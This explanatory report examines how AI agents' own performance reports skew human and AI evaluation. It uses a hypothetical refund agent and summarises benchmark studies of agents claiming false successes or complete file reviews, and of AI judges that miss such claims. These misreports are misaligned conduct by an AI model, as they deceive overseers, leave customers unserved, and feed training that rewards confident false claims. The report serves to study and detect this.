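# How AI systems' performance reports influence the people who evaluate them

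## How a system's own report enters its evaluation

A performance report is an account of how well an AI system, or a person who works with one, has done a job. It can be a sentence at the end of a task, a score out of five, or a chart on a manager's screen. People who oversee AI systems rely on these reports because the work is too long or too fast to watch. Very often, the system under review wrote the report or supplied its numbers. A supervisor who has already read that a case went well may judge the case differently from one who has not. If she does, her approval is no longer an independent check on the report.

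For example, a firm might use a language model as a customer-service agent, with software tools for looking up records and taking actions. The agent closes 1,000 cases and writes a summary of each. The summaries feed a dashboard, which the firm's supervisor reads before opening a sample of cases and marking each as a success or a failure. In one of the 1,000 cases, a customer asked for a refund for a broken kettle. The agent called the refund tool and the call failed, but the agent wrote "refund issued" in its summary.

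### From the work to the record

The kettle case goes through seven steps. The system acts and then reports. A rule or a model scores the report, a dashboard displays the score, and the supervisor judges the case. The firm records her judgement, and someone later uses the record to tune the system or approve it for wider use.

An agent's report of its work can differ from what it did. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic for engineers who test agents, separates the transcript of a run (everything the agent wrote, plus its tool calls and their results) from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If an agent tells a customer that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The kettle summary is a false success, a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. If the agent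 had also written that it checked the warranty terms, when its transcript contains no such lookup, that would be an overclaim, a report of work that the transcript shows it did not do.

Next the firm needs a rule for counting a case as resolved, and in real products such a rule can assume a lot. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, charges $0.99 per resolution. It counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped, and also when the customer leaves without asking for more help, which it calls an assumed resolution. A customer who leaves in frustration counts too, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the case to a person. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom takes the resolution off the bill. Under that rule, the case of the kettle customer, who believed the agent and left, counts as resolved until she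 notices that no money has arrived and goes back to the same chat.

Some firms use a second model, called an AI judge, at this step. According to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, a large language model verifies the conversations that carry a "resolved" flag. Whether a judge catches the kettle case depends on whether it reads the payments ledger, which shows no refund, or only the conversation, a polite exchange that appears to end in a refund. Anthropic's sample test for a refund task uses a model to grade the agent's empathy and clarity, and code to check the database for the refund.

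The dashboard then adds the scores together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides any supervised use of AI into a task layer, where the system does its work, and an oversight layer, which consists of the people, tools and rules used to supervise it. Dashboards belong to the oversight layer, and they are useful there because some faults, such as unequal treatment of different groups, appear only across many cases. But a resolution rate does not distinguish the kettle case from any other closed case.

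The same framework describes the overseer's work as a loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding, intervening, and monitoring again. According to the framework, monitoring succeeds only if the right information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Training can help her notice and interpret information, but it can't help her detect a missing ledger entry that no screen shows her.

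Suppose the supervisor opens the kettle case, reads the summary and marks it a success. The file now contains a human confirmation, but unless the firm logs what she opened, nothing in it shows whether she also checked the ledger. The record then goes to people who study the system's behaviour over many tasks and retrain or redesign it, work that Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe a potential loop in which a tired reviewer approves quickly, developers treat the approval as evidence of success, and training then favours whatever wins quick approval, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This can happen without any developer intending it. The paper argues for the loop but does not measure it in a working product.

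### Reports on the system and reports on the operator

A system can also score a person instead of reporting on itself, and a manager then reviews that person with the score in view. The firm in the example still employs staff for the calls that the agent hands over. Suppose the same software rates each of their calls, and a manager who heard none of the calls reads the ratings before an appraisal. The ratings then play the same role in judging the staff as the agent's summaries played in judging the agent. But a staff member with an unfair rating knows what happened on the call and has a reason to object, whereas the agent will not dispute a score that flatters it and the kettle customer never sees the dashboard. The staff member's objection only helps if the manager is willing to look past the rating.

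The two forms combine when the operator also oversees the system. Gaube and colleagues treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can hold at the same time. For example, a radiologist who works with a diagnostic tool also overrides its mistakes and reports them. Mitchell and colleagues find the same double role among users of AI agents, who pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions.

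In the example, suppose the supervisor also runs the agent, and the dashboard shows her own manager how often she overrules it and how long she spends on each case. If she marks the kettle case as a failure, the agent's success rate falls and her override rate rises. Her manager may conclude that she is careful, or that she is slow and difficult. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking review times and override rates for a legitimate purpose, detecting fading attention, but they warn that firms can use the same data to evaluate reviewers' performance.

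*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites research on NarxCare, software that gives American prescribers risk scores for their patients. Doctors who prescribe outside its recommendations risk being flagged as "overprescribers", damaging their reputation and possibly losing their licence. A doctor may therefore go along with the software while privately thinking it is wrong.

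### Terms and where they come from

*Ground truth* means the answers or labels that a test treats as correct. In the kettle example, it is the entry in the payments ledger, or the lack of one. These labels can be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking problem in a public benchmark after it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the user a better solution than the one labelled correct.

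*Independent evidence* is evidence about performance that the system did not produce, select or summarise. The ledger qualifies, but the agent's summary does not. A genuine thank-you email from a customer does not qualify either if the agent chose which email to show.

*Anchoring* is the tendency of estimates to move towards a value seen beforehand, whether or not that value is informative. In the classic demonstration, described in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune spin, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped at, and then gave their own estimates. The median estimate was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. A reviewer who sees "4.6 out of 5" on the dashboard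 before rating a case herself is in a similar position, but unlike the wheel's random number, a quality score usually carries some information, so she may be right to move towards it.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and in particular from aviation. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator experiment by Mosier and others in which pilots faced an engine fire and an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the healthy engine. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

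*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with Mosier, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In Skitka's first experiment, 80 students used a simulated flight display with gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. She told this half that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

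The students with the aid underrated it, guessing that it caught about 81 per cent of events when it caught 94, so too much trust in the aid does not fully explain these numbers. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found the bias in novices and experts, in individuals and teams, and identified attention as central to explaining it. At the customer-service firm, the supervisor makes an omission error if she passes over the kettle case because the dashboard raised no alarm, and a commission error if she marks the refund as paid even though the empty ledger is open beside her.

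*Deference* means adopting the system's verdict in place of one's own. A supervisor defers if she marks the kettle case as a failure, then changes her mark after seeing that the agent reported it as "resolved." Jovchevski and colleagues use this idea to distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without consulting available contrary evidence, which they regard as a kind of negligence. In the strong form, the person attends to that evidence but follows the machine anyway, which they regard as misplaced deference.

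### Why agreement does not prove bias

Following a system's report is often sensible. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly when a system reliably does much better than people at a task whose results people cannot verify or would take unreasonably long to verify. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and students without it to about 84. The aid made students better overall but much worse at the events it missed, which are the ones where a human monitor is needed.

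Reviewers can over-rely on a system by accepting its output when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting its output when it is right. A count of how often people side with the system is not enough to tell good reliance from bad, which requires ground truth. In a study by Rosbach and others that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. The change improved the estimate in 29 of those cases and overturned a correct assessment in the other 38.

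A person who gives the same wrong answer as the machine shows automation bias only if they had contrary evidence they could have used. Jovchevski and colleagues count only information that someone with the expertise the role requires could recognise as contradictory, and they exclude information that is on file but too difficult to reach. If the supervisor has no access to the payments ledger, her mark on the kettle case is mistaken but not biased, and whoever designed her screen is at fault.

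People also agree with machines for reasons other than believing them. The same paper cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think that risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, were especially reliable. They still preferred to use the tools because a decision that follows one carries less personal and professional risk, though to an observer those decisions would look like trust.

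To show that the report caused an error, an investigator needs cases where the report is known to be wrong, contrary evidence available to the reviewer, and a comparison group that judged the same cases without seeing the report. Laboratory experiments can meet all three conditions, but only for the step at which a person judges. The other steps require other kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Step it tests | What it leaves open |
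|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | Judgement: how much a second opinion adds once it depends on the first | How strongly real reviewers depend on the report |
| Audits of agents' reports against transcripts and final states | Reporting | Whether any reviewer believed the false reports |
| Experiments on AI judges | Scoring | What a person would do with the resulting score |
| Studies of dashboards, stated accuracy and confidence | Display | How the effect holds up over months of routine work |
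| Experiments on people who see a score or answer first | Judgement | What the firm later does with the judgement |
| Court and inquiry records | Recording and use, chiefly where a system scores operators | How common such cases are |
| Developers' measurements of their own systems | Reporting and scoring, and the use of both in release decisions | Whether an outsider would get the same figures |
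| Trials of review procedures | Judgement, after a change in what the reviewer sees or when | Whether a busy firm would keep to the procedure |

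## What theory predicts when a check is not independent

Suppose the agent actually resolved 800 of the firm's 1,000 cases. The supervisor does not know this figure, and her review is meant to estimate it. Because the example fixes the true rate at 80 per cent, we can calculate how far the firm's record departs from it when her judgement depends on the agent's report. The rates here are invented to show how a record becomes inflated, and a real firm would have to measure its own.

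### What a claim of success is worth

The agent reports success in 98 per cent of the 800 cases it resolved and 75 per cent of the 200 it failed, which gives 784 true reports and 150 false ones. The dashboard counts all 934 as successes and shows a success rate of 93 per cent.

When the supervisor opens a case marked "resolved", the chance that the claim is true is 784 out of 934, or about 84 per cent. If she knew the agent's overall success rate, she could have put the chance at 80 per cent without reading the claim at all. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, expresses the same calculation:

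P(success | claim) = (0.98 × 0.80) / (0.98 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20) ≈ 0.84

The claim adds only four points because the agent makes it almost as often after failing as after succeeding. If the agent claimed success in only 10 per cent of its failures, the same claim would raise the probability that it had succeeded to 97.5 per cent. The US FDA applies the same rule to medical tests, noting in its statistical guidance that a test has no diagnostic value if it comes out positive equally often in people with and without the condition.

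An admission of failure from this agent is much stronger evidence than a claim of success. The agent reports failure in 50 of the cases it failed and, by mistake, in 16 that it resolved. A case reported as failed has a 76 per cent chance of being a real failure, up from 20 per cent before the report. The supervisor can reasonably believe most of these admissions while giving little weight to the agent's claims of success.

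All of this depends on the overall success rate and the rate of false claims. The dashboard shows neither, so someone has to compare the agent's reports with records of its work to find both rates.

### How a reported score moves a rating

A simple formula can represent anchoring:

J = (1 − w)E + wR

Here E is the rating the supervisor would give on the evidence alone, R is the score the system reports, and J is the rating she actually gives. The weight w is how much the report influences her, from 0 if she ignores the score to 1 if she copies it. The formula is an illustration, not an established law of judgement.

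The wheel-of-fortune experiment gives a rough idea of how large w can be. The two numbers on the wheel were 55 points apart, and the two groups' median estimates were 20 points apart. If both groups would otherwise have given the same estimate, w was 20/55, or about 0.36, even though the numbers carried no information about the question.

Suppose the supervisor has the same w. From the transcript alone she would rate a case 2.5 out of 5, but the dashboard shows 4.6. Her rating becomes 0.64 × 2.5 + 0.36 × 4.6, or about 3.3. If the pass mark is 3, the reported score has turned a fail into a pass. It would do the same for any other case reported at 4.6 if she would otherwise have rated it between 2.1 and 3. The gap between her rating and the dashboard's also shrinks from 2.1 points to 1.3, so a manager who compares the two will think the dashboard is more accurate than it is.

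Adding supervisors does not solve this. Averaging ten ratings cancels out some of the individual mistakes in E, but it does not reduce wR, which is the same in every rating.

If the score is informative, J can be the best available rating of a single case. But if the firm also uses J to test R, the two will agree more than they should because J already contains R, so only E can serve as the test. The formula assumes that w stays the same from case to case, but a real supervisor might discount a score that looks absurd.

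### Errors that the reviewer misses

Suppose the supervisor reviews all 1,000 cases, marks each one as a success or a failure, and never rejects a case the agent resolved. She then marks all 800 resolved cases as successes. If she catches 70 per cent of the 200 failures, she misses 60, and the record shows 86 per cent accuracy. If she catches 40 per cent, she misses 120, and the record shows 92 per cent. The agent's work is the same in both reviews, but the less careful review records higher accuracy.

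If a is the true success rate and c is the share of failures she catches, the recorded rate is a + (1 − a)(1 − c). A firm that sees only a high recorded rate cannot tell whether the agent succeeds often or she misses many of its failures. Suppose a second agent resolves only 75 per cent of its cases but writes such convincing summaries that she catches just a fifth of its failures. Its recorded rate would be 95 per cent, well above the first agent's rate under the more careful review.

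Missed errors also make the agent's reports look more honest. The agent admitted 50 of its 200 failures, or 25 per cent. Suppose the supervisor catches all 50, since the agent pointed them out, and her other catches are false claims. In the 70 per cent review, the file contains 140 known failures, so the agent appears to have admitted 36 per cent of them. In the 40 per cent review, it contains only 80, so the agent appears to have admitted 62.5 per cent. *Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy* describes the same mechanism in medical screening trials. When a trial misclassifies people with the disease as disease-free, the number of known cases falls and the investigators overestimate the test's sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects.

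The direction of the error depends on the assumption that she rejects no good work. If she missed 60 failures and also rejected 60 resolved cases, the record would show the true rate of 80 per cent, even though 120 of its 1,000 labels would be wrong. A supervisor who distrusted the agent could even record a rate below the true one. The record is inflated only if she wrongly accepts more cases than she wrongly rejects. Anchoring and automation bias would produce that pattern when the agent nearly always claims success.

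### Re-examining only the disagreements

A firm that doubts its labels may recheck some of them, and the obvious choice is those that disagree with the system. Suppose the agent also decides whether each customer qualifies for a refund, yes or no, and gets 800 of 1,000 decisions right. Staff who have not seen its decisions label the same cases and are right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the agent was right.

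The agent and the staff agree on the 720 cases where both are right and on the 20 where both are wrong, since two wrong answers must match when only two answers are possible. Agreement is therefore 74 per cent, which understates the agent's accuracy. A senior colleague then reviews the 260 disagreements, and the firm replaces the staff labels with her verdicts.

| Agent | Staff label | Cases | Match at first | Match after a perfect re-review | Match if the re-reviewer accepts half of the agent's errors |
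|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 740 | 820 | 910 |

A perfect re-review of the disputed cases puts the agent's accuracy at 82 per cent. That is closer to the truth than 74 per cent, but still too high, because nobody looked again at the 20 cases where both were wrong. If the senior colleague sides with the agent on half of the 180 disputed cases that the agent got wrong, the agent's apparent accuracy rises to 91 per cent.

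The 82 per cent figure also holds only if the staff make their mistakes independently of the agent. If all 100 staff errors fell on cases that the agent also got wrong, agreement would start at 90 per cent and stay there after a perfect re-review. Errors can overlap in this way when annotators start from a model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an annotation experiment, measured the resulting inflation in agreement.

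Medical statisticians call this procedure discrepant analysis. The FDA advises against using it to calculate a test's performance and works through an example with 220 people. A new test and an imperfect older method agree on 211 of them, or 95.9 per cent. After a definitive test settles the nine disagreements, apparent agreement rises to 99.5 per cent. But when the definitive test is applied to all 220 people, the new test is right for 212, or 96.4 per cent, and both methods are wrong for seven. The distortion is worse among people who have the condition. The new test detects 44 of 51, or 86 per cent, but appears to detect 45 of 46, or 98 per cent, when only the disagreements are rechecked.

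As the FDA points out, re-reviewing only the disagreements can never lower the apparent figure, because it can turn disagreements into agreements but leaves the existing agreements alone. In the refund example, even tossing a coin for each of the 260 disagreements would raise the figure to 87 per cent on average, higher than the perfect re-review would. In the FDA's view, an unbiased estimate needs a definitive second test and a second look at some of the agreements.

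Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, disputes the claim by defenders of discrepant analysis that it causes little bias in estimates of specificity, the share of people without a condition whom a test correctly clears. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) found that the bias usually makes the new test look more accurate than it is. The size of the bias depends on the accuracy of all three tests and on how many of the specimens are abnormal.

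Investigating disagreements is still worthwhile if the results are not used to change the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports the results of further tests on disputed samples but does not use them to recalculate the panel's performance.

*GROND* (Jing, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that measures abnormal patterns in EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, from critically ill patients. For one family of patterns, the study's primary annotator re-examined every recording where the system's frequency estimate differed from the expert label by more than 0.5 hertz. The annotator judged the system right in 94 per cent of these recordings, and the team corrected the labels.

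The corrections may well be right. These frequencies are hard to read by eye, and on an earlier set of recordings the experts agreed with one another only moderately about the same family of patterns. But the re-review covered only the large disagreements, so it could not reveal errors that the label and the system shared. The paper's account of the re-review also does not state whether the annotator knew which estimate came from the system. The 94 per cent figure therefore describes only the disputed recordings, and anyone calculating accuracy on the corrected labels would also need to check some undisputed ones. The study's main claims have a firmer basis. Four experts, three of whom did not help develop the algorithm, independently scored 200 recordings of each pattern type, and the system agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

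Another task in the same study is closer to the anchoring formula. For a different family of patterns, the annotator's screen showed a default frequency calculated by software. The annotator confirmed it for 594 recordings and corrected it for 399, or about 40%. The annotator was clearly not approving every default, but it is impossible to tell from the confirmations how often they would have reached the same value without seeing one.

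Annotators can also remove disagreements by talking them over. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) criticise education researchers who report only that they discussed disagreements until agreement reached a threshold. Unless the researchers explain how they settled each kind of dispute, high agreement afterwards may reflect the annotators' shared habits.

### Opening only the flagged cases

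Reviewing 1,000 cases takes a long time, so the firm may ask the supervisor to open only flagged cases. Suppose a case is flagged if the agent reports failure or the customer complains, and that the 80 flagged cases contain 60 of the 200 failures. She judges all 80 correctly. The firm counts the other 920 as successes and reports 94 per cent accuracy.

The supervisor made no mistakes here, so the inflation comes entirely from the choice of cases. The kettle case still counts as a success because the customer did not complain. The supervisor's own record is also misleading, because she caught every failure she saw but saw only 30 per cent of all failures.

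Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, analyse a similar arrangement in cancer screening, where the result of one test decides who receives a second. The second test's accuracy is then measured only in the people who received it, and may differ from its accuracy in everyone. The broader term is verification bias, which can arise when investigators know the truth for only some cases and those cases are not typical. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, a paper on evidence in laboratory medicine, gives the re-testing of disagreements as an example.

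The firm can correct much of the error by also opening a random sample of the unflagged cases. Of the 920, 140 are failures, so a sample of 100 would contain about 15 on average. Scaling that up to all 920 and adding the 60 known failures gives an estimate close to the true 80 per cent. The estimate is imprecise because a sample of 100 could easily contain as few as 8 failures or as many as 22, which would put it anywhere from 87 to 74 per cent, but even 87 is well below 94.

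*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test of whether a model can replace human annotators. The test compares the model with at least three people on 50 to 100 randomly chosen examples, so the model's output does not influence which examples the people see. However, the standard is the people's collective answer, so the test would not expose a mistake that the people and the model share.

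### Tuning the next version on the record

Suppose the firm trains the agent's next version on the supervisor's labels from the review in which she caught 40 per cent of the failures. She caught all 50 that the agent admitted, but only 30 of the 150 that it reported as successes. So a failed case received a good label 80 per cent of the time when the agent claimed success, and never when it admitted failure. Training that rewards good labels would therefore favour claiming success after a failure.

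If the next version claims success in every case, and the supervisor still catches a fifth of the false claims, the recorded success rate rises from 92 to 96 per cent while the true rate stays at 80. Mitchell and colleagues described this loop, which requires the failures she misses to share a feature that training can reinforce, such as a confident summary. If she missed admitted and unadmitted failures equally often, her labels would still contain errors, but they would not favour one kind of report over the other.

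*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that once a language model's evaluations influence how developers design or train a search system, further evaluation by that model may simply reinforce itself. The paper recommends human annotators as an independent safeguard, but their independence depends on how they work. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues that the circularity remains under a common arrangement in which a model proposes a decision and a person corrects it when they disagree.

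Inflated labels can also hide a real improvement. In the refund example, after the senior colleague has sided with the agent on half of its disputed errors, 110 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, and all of them match the agent's mistakes. The agent scores 91 per cent against these labels, while a new version that made every decision correctly would score only 89 per cent. A firm that trusted this comparison would keep the old version. After a perfect re-review, only 20 labels would be wrong, and the new version would score 98 per cent and the old one 82 per cent. The staff's original mistakes are the same in both cases, so the reversal is due to the senior colleague's deference.

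## Agents' reports compared with records of their work

In the refund example, the customer-service agent claims success in a hypothetical 75 per cent of the cases it fails. Researchers have measured the equivalent rate for real agents by comparing what an agent reports with a record it did not write, such as the final state of a database or a log of the files it opened.

### Claims of success checked against a database

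Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false success in recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In tau2-bench, an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline, a retailer or a telecoms company, while another program plays the customer. When the conversation ends, the benchmark's code checks whether the database is in the state the task required. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the agents failed the task in 1,730 of them.

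Advani used text patterns to sort these failures by the agent's last message. A failure counted as a false success if the agent claimed to have completed an action, with wording such as "successfully" or "all set". It counted as an honest failure if the agent admitted a problem or handed the customer to a person. Advani labelled messages ambiguous if they matched both sets of patterns or neither. A manual check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5 per cent of them.

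By this method, 616 of the 1,730 failures were false successes, 753 were honest and 361 were ambiguous. False successes made up 45 per cent of failures in the airline tasks and 47 or 48 per cent in the retail tasks (the paper gives both figures). In the paper's opening example, an airline agent tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund, but the database contains no record of one.

The share of false successes in the telecoms tasks was only 3 per cent. In these tasks the simulated customer can check the system independently, whereas in the airline and retail tasks only the agent can change anything. A customer who can see that the fault remains may say so before the agent closes the case. However, the figure is based on 15 false successes in a single domain, and telecoms tasks also differ from airline and retail tasks in other ways. Advani treats the result as an observation that needs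 testing in more settings where the customer can check the system.

In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents carry out tasks in simulated apps, including apps for payments, shopping and music. Many agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so nobody has to interpret their wording. The benchmark's tests then check the database. Among the 1,879 failed runs with a stated status, agents had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8 per cent).

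That figure covers only part of AppWorld. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success" when they finished. Including them would have raised the rate. Advani also excluded 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing a status. Counting those as failures with no claim of success would have lowered the rate. The models tested, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, were old by 2026 standards.

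On tau2-bench, where the models were newer, the share of failures that the agent reported as successes ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in these runs it tended to reason that the action should have worked, and it did not check whether it had.

### Whether a monitor can spot a false success

A firm with thousands of cases might use an AI judge to find the false successes. Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on 295 tau2-bench runs. Each judge read the conversation and the tool results, but not the final database, then decided whether the agent had completed the task and rated its confidence.

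Advani scored them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

The highest score from any judge was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's last message from the transcript. The same judge scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, which the agent never had. Confident wording appears to contribute to the judges' errors. Three of the judges gave honest failures an average failure score 0.27 to 0.36 higher than false successes, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the agent had failed in both groups. AI judges also make errors for reasons unrelated to an agent's claims of success.

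On AppWorld, the best judge's AUROC was only 0.54, but this result is harder to interpret. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, and the two groups were false successes and honest failures. The agent had failed in every run, so the right answer was always no. A judge that always answered correctly would have no reason to score one group higher, and its AUROC could also be close to 0.5. The result therefore shows that the judges' scores do not indicate which of the failed agents claimed success, but it does not measure how well the judges detect failure.

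Advani also trained much simpler programs on labelled runs. One added up weights assigned to each word and pair of words in the tau2-bench text. It reached an AUROC of 0.85 on tasks absent from its training data, and a slightly more complex version reached 0.83. On AppWorld, a similar program using only the sequence of the agent's requests to the apps reached 0.95, although it too was separating false successes from honest failures.

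These programs take about a millisecond per run, but they learn the vocabulary of the domain they are trained on. When Advani trained them on airline cases and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, their AUROC fell to 0.70 or below. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both the programs and the AI judges in roughly 20 to 25 per cent of cases.

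One of Advani's comparisons overstates the programs' advantage. The paper reports that if people can review only the most suspicious 10 per cent of runs, the trained program finds 72 per cent of the false successes and the best judge finds 13 per cent. Yet 50 per cent of the program's flags were correct, compared with 58 per cent of the judge's. Two monitors that flag the same share of the same runs cannot produce these figures, because the one with the higher share of correct flags would also find more of the false successes.

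The figures imply that false successes made up about 7 per cent of the runs in the program's test and nearly half of those in the judge's test. Even a perfect judge would find little more than a fifth of the false successes in the judge's test if it could flag only a tenth of the runs. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, so the program's score of 0.83, against 0.64 for the judge, is better evidence that it ranks tau2-bench runs more accurately.

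### Claims of a complete review checked against a transcript

An evaluator who checks the final state of a database can find a missing refund but can't tell whether an agent read everything it claims to have read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested such claims with OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. Three tasks concern code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100 files), and a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files). In the fourth, the agent checks 240 mathematical proofs, and in the fifth, it plans a software team's next period of work from 519 documents.

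The researchers ran eight commercial models, each in its developer's command-line tool, and four open-weight models in Anthropic's tool, Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs. The researchers instructed each agent to state how it had scoped its review and put no pressure on it to cheat. Every collection was small enough for each commercial model to take in at once.

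The researchers' code counted a file as touched if the output of the agent's tools included at least one line found in that file and no other. The line could appear in a search result or be read by a subagent, but the file's name alone did not count. Even by this generous standard, the agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9 per cent).

An AI judge then sorted the 774 incomplete runs by what the agent told the user. The table's last column gives the share of planted defects that the agents failed to report.

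| Category | What happened | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | The agent saw at least one unique line of every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Admission | The agent disclosed that its review was incomplete | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Omission | The agent neither disclosed the gap nor claimed a full review | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Overclaim | The agent claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

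In one overclaim, Claude Sonnet 5 touched only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but omitted that it had not opened 85 of them. Some agents admitted what they had not read, which shows that an honest report was possible. Claude Opus 5, for example, read 74 of the proofs line by line and told the user that 113 unread proofs in one folder were the main gap in its review.

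Smyth and colleagues count both omissions and overclaims as "misleading". Of the 774 incomplete runs, 622 (80.4 per cent) were misleading, with rates ranging from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that read more of the material were not reliably more honest about what they had left out. Those that had read less than a tenth of it claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

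The judge here, Claude Opus 4.8, had an easier task than Advani's judges, which performed badly, so there is more reason to trust it. It received the agent's final report together with the computed list of files that the agent had and had not touched, so it only had to decide what the report claimed about coverage. It judged each run eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91 per cent of the runs. Most of the split verdicts were between omission and overclaim, which does not affect the combined rate. Repetition can't reveal mistakes that the judge makes every time, and finding those would require people to label the same reports.

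### What the planted defects add

Each task contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off or an error in a proof. Before the main runs, the researchers listed every line needed to identify each defect. They also confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, and no longer did so after they repaired it.

The agents that overclaimed missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that touched every file. They missed 720 of the 1,237 defects they could have found, compared with 342 of 1,055 for the other group. Much of the gap probably comes from unread material, and the claim itself did not cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2 per cent of the defects for which they had seen all the evidence, but only 1.8 per cent of the others.

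The agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more defects, partly because many of their runs came from the proof task, where defects were harder to notice. But an admission gives a supervisor a reason to look further, while she may stop checking if the agent says it has read everything.

By this measure, a review counted as complete if the agent touched every file, even if it left many lines unread. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8 per cent covered less than half of the lines. In one complete run, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 proofs but saw only 57 per cent of the lines. The benchmark therefore undercounts exaggerated claims of thorough reading.

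Models did not always report a defect they were shown, either. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to approve the proof, in some runs it did so and restated the faulty step in its correct form. In those runs it also reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. They suggest that the model may have reconstructed a familiar argument without checking the one on the page, but they have not established this as the cause.

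### Requiring agents to delegate

An agent can divide a long job among subagents, which do parts of the work and report back. To test whether delegating helps, the researchers ran six of the Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, requiring delegation in half of the runs and prohibiting it in the other half.

Agents that delegated did better work than agents working alone. On average they touched 97.3 per cent of the files, compared with 86.9 per cent, and reported 69.6 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 49.9 per cent. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600 with delegation, but the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 80.7 to 93.8 per cent.

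Despite that rise, the percentages correspond to a fall in misleading reports overall, from 276 without delegation (46 per cent of all runs) to 183 with it (30.5 per cent). So a supervisor who receives a report from a delegating agent is less likely to have been misled, but if the review is incomplete, she is less likely to learn that from the report. Agents that delegated may also have completed the easier reviews and left the harder ones unfinished, so the higher rate among incomplete reviews does not show that delegating made an agent less honest about the same gap.

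OverclaimBench's rates come from demanding tasks, which use large collections with evidence spread across several files. Its designers chose these collections partly because they are realistic and partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its developer.

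### What developers have acknowledged

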